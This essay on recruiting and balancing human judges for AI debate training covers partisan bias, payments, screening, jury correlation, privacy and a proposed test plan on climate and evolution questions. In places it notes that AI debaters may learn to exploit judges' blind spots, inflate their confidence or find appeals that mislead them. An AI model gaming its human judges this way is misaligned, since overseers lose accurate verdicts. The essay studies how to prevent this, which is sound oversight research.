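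Private verdicts protect a judge's reputation. Judges should also decide without learning one another's politics. *Epistemic spillovers* (Marks, Copland and colleagues, 2019) reports experiments in which people preferred to learn from those who shared their political views, even on unrelated tasks and even when others were more accurate. If Ruth knew that two other judges were evangelicals, she might follow them on a debate about enzymes. Privacy can make judges less careful, though, because people tend to judge more carefully when they expect to explain themselves. Judges could therefore write their reasons for the researchers only.

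Payments for accuracy address a different problem, since they can reduce careless guessing and expressive responding. In *Do you really believe that?*, about 15% of Republicans strongly denied that temperatures had risen over the past century, but no comparable extreme group appeared when participants were paid for accurate estimates. Researchers need an answer key to decide who gets paid, so they could pay judges only for questions with known answers, mixed in with the others. If judges reject the key, researchers would learn little from their paid verdicts about how they will vote when there is no key.

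Researchers can also hide a judge's affiliation from the debaters so that they can't tailor their arguments to it. This is easy at first, but if judges can ask questions, as in the COVID-19 study, their questions may reveal their affiliation. And if 80% of the judges during training are Democrats, the debaters will learn what Democrats reward without knowing the politics of any one judge. Hiding affiliation therefore works best with a balanced pool of judges.

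### Screening judges by their record

Researchers could select judges who have often reached true conclusions that they didn't like. That record is more relevant than general knowledge or education, and it would give Ruth a chance to qualify whatever her beliefs. Irving and Askell compare the search for good judges to the search for "superforecasters", amateurs who predicted world events better than many professionals and kept doing so for years. They warn that nobody knows whether judging ability carries over from one subject to another, and that filtering judges could introduce bias.

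Screening judges takes a lot of time. Suppose each candidate judges 20 debates in which the true answer is uncongenial to them, and needs 13 correct verdicts to pass. A candidate who is right 40% of the time would pass only about 2% of the time. One who is right 70% of the time would pass about 77% of the time, so nearly a quarter of these better judges would still fail. At 11 minutes a debate, the test would take each candidate nearly four hours.

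Evidence from fact-checking suggests that screening judges mainly reduces how many are needed. Allen, Arechar and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, asked 1,128 Americans to rate the accuracy of news articles from their headlines and opening lines. Three professional fact-checkers researched each of the study's 207 articles, which Facebook had supplied. When the publisher's name was shown, the average rating of a politically balanced crowd of 22 people matched the fact-checkers' average better than individual fact-checkers matched one another.

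People who knew more about politics or scored higher on a test of reflective thinking agreed more with the fact-checkers. But a balanced crowd of 26 drawn only from the higher-scoring half did not do significantly better than an ordinary balanced crowd of the same size. Screening did roughly halve the number of people needed to match the level of agreement between fact-checkers. Less able raters seem to do little harm in a large crowd if their errors are scattered.

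Crowds of Democrats agreed with the fact-checkers more than crowds of Republicans did. But agreement with fact-checkers is only a stand-in for truth, and the fact-checkers often disagreed with each other, especially about politics, so this result doesn't make an all-Democrat panel the right choice for debate training. Allen and colleagues chose not to pay people for matching the fact-checkers, because this would have exposed the crowd to the same complaints of liberal bias that fact-checkers face. Also, no one in the study tried to learn what would fool the crowd, as trained debaters would.

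### Panels that share a bias

Voudouris (2026), in *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, proposes letting juries of people decide AI debates. Voudouris argues that debaters can steer their arguments towards a single judge's blind spots. A jury helps if its members' errors are relatively uncorrelated, but combining their verdicts can amplify a bias they share. The experiment by Carro and colleagues was consistent with this, since majorities that began with a false general belief were usually still wrong after a debate.

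Yet groups that agree politically can sometimes correct themselves. Joshua Becker, Ethan Porter and Damon Centola put people in all-Democrat or all-Republican groups and asked them to estimate figures, such as the change in unemployment under Barack Obama. Participants saw other members' answers and could revise their own. According to George Washington University's *Echo Chambers May Not Be as Dangerous as You Think* (2019), their answers became 35% more accurate. The two parties' answers also moved closer together, although Democrats and Republicans had no contact with each other.

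This seems to contradict the model, in which a one-sided panel makes uncongenial errors worse, but the tasks were different. People who give numerical estimates can be biased in the same direction and still disagree widely. If the more accurate members are surer of their answers and change them less, the group will move towards the truth. When people vote for one of two debaters, someone almost persuaded by one casts the same vote as someone certain the other is right.

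The participants were also trying to be accurate, and nobody rewarded a debater for misleading them. Becker cautioned that a group that wanted to stir up controversy might behave differently. *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* found that the benefit of exchanging answers depends on what people believe at the start. A one-party panel might therefore do well on a question about unemployment but badly on one where most of its members make the same mistake.

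It would be easy to ask debate judges for a probability instead of a vote. A good debate might move Ruth from 5% to 35% on common ancestry, which would change the panel's average probability but not its majority vote. *Probabilistic social learning improves the public's judgments of news veracity* compared the two formats among people who judged news items in politically mixed networks, and found an advantage for sharing probabilities. But if the probability becomes the reward, debaters may learn to make judges overconfident. Rahman and colleagues found that judges were already overconfident after both debate and consultancy, especially when they reported confidence above 80%.

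It is also unclear whether judges should talk to each other before deciding. UK AISI's research agenda *Cognitive Science* lists discussion, pooling several people's verdicts and giving more weight to confident judges as open questions. In experiments by Carro and colleagues, discussion did not improve people's accuracy. Among identical AI judges, those in the minority who were right gave in more often than those who were wrong, despite having been more confident. Until there is better evidence, having judges decide separately seems safer for charged questions.

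### Fairness and privacy

To balance a panel, someone has to ask the judges about their politics or religion. European data protection law treats both as sensitive information, and people in some places could lose a job or face violence if their answers leaked. Researchers can reduce the risk by asking only about the belief in question. For example, they can ask whether a judge thinks humans evolved without asking which church she attends. They can also store the answers separately from names and delete them once the panel has finished.

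Rejecting judges for their beliefs is also unfair if those beliefs don't affect their verdicts. In the COVID-19 debates, sceptical judges ended up almost as accurate as mainstream ones, so a rule against sceptics would have excluded many capable people. Screening judges by their track record is fairer, as long as each group faces equally difficult questions. A test that used only truths that embarrass conservatives would mostly exclude conservatives, even if liberals were just as biased about other things.

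Balancing two large groups can leave out everyone else. Allen and colleagues point out that America's main parties are roughly equal in size, so neither heavily outweighs the other in an average. They warn that elsewhere a majority could use averaging to certify falsehoods about an ethnic minority. A panel that reflected the population might include no members of a small religious group, even when the question was about that group. Giving the group extra seats would help it to be heard, but the researchers would have to decide how many, and no formula can make that choice neutral.

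### A plan for two questions

The following plan applies these ideas to one question about climate change and one about evolution. Nobody has tested the plan as a whole, and its sample sizes and pass marks are suggestions. At first, both questions would be used only as tests and would not affect the debaters' rewards.

| | Climate change | Evolution |
|---|---|---|
| Charged question | Did human activity or a stronger Sun cause most of the warming since 1950? | Do humans and chimpanzees share an ancestor? |
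| Neutral partner | Did a factory's hot waste water or sunnier summers warm a lake? | Do two old manuscripts descend from the same earlier copy? |
| A truth the other side may dislike | The number of hurricanes and typhoons worldwide has not clearly risen in recent decades. | Ernst Haeckel's famous drawings exaggerated how alike the embryos of different animals look. |
| Who steps aside | People paid by energy companies or climate campaigns | People paid to promote or oppose the teaching of evolution |

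The evidence in each pair of debates should match as closely as possible. The climate debate can use the fact that the Sun's output has not risen since satellites began measuring it, and the lake debate can use local records that show no increase in sunshine. In the manuscript debate, the evidence is that the two texts contain the same copying mistakes, much as humans and chimpanzees have the same broken gene.

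For the climate question, researchers could recruit 40 people who blame human activity for warming and 40 who don't. Asking people directly would be better than going by party, because about a fifth of Republicans do blame human activity. Each person would give a probability before and after judging five charged debates, along with some neutral ones on unrelated topics. In about half of the charged debates, the true answer would be one the person is likely to find unwelcome. Each side would produce 200 charged verdicts, which would take about 37 hours in total. The margin of error for each side's overall accuracy would be about 7 percentage points, or somewhat more because the same people judge several debates. For the questions with unwelcome answers alone, it would be about 10 points.

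The researchers would then compare each side's accuracy on congenial, uncongenial and neutral questions. If both sides did about equally well on all three, loyalty would be a minor concern, and the researchers could choose judges mainly for skill. If each side did well only on congenial questions, as in the model, the researchers would use panels with five or six members from each side. If both sides did badly on the same questions, no mixture of the two would help, and the researchers should change the debate format or leave those questions out of training.

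A panel that passed could start to reward debaters on similar climate questions. Its verdicts would be private, and the debaters would get no information about the judges. The researchers would use new test questions after each stage of training, because the debaters might have found an appeal that worked on judges from both sides. They would stop using the verdicts if the truth won less than half of the vote on the test questions, or if the gap between the two sides kept growing.

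The evolution question needs a different panel. In Pew's 2023–24 survey, 17% of Americans said that humans had always existed in their present form, so a random panel of 11 would contain about two people who held that view. With the numbers in the model, such a panel would be right about 99% of the time. But it would be right mainly because most of its members liked the answer, even if the debate never changed a sceptic's mind. Researchers would therefore have to recruit extra sceptics and report the sceptics' accuracy separately. They should also distinguish between religious and non-religious people who accept evolution, since the two groups may trust different sources.

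The wording of the question also matters more here. If the researchers ask Ruth whether humans evolved, she may feel they are asking her to renounce her church. They could instead ask which debater's answer fits the evidence better. She can answer that without saying what she believes, and a reward only requires her to pick the right debater. The researchers could test the wording by randomly assigning half of the sceptics to each version. If Ruth can recognise the stronger case while still rejecting evolution, she may be a more useful judge than someone who would have voted for evolution without reading the debate.
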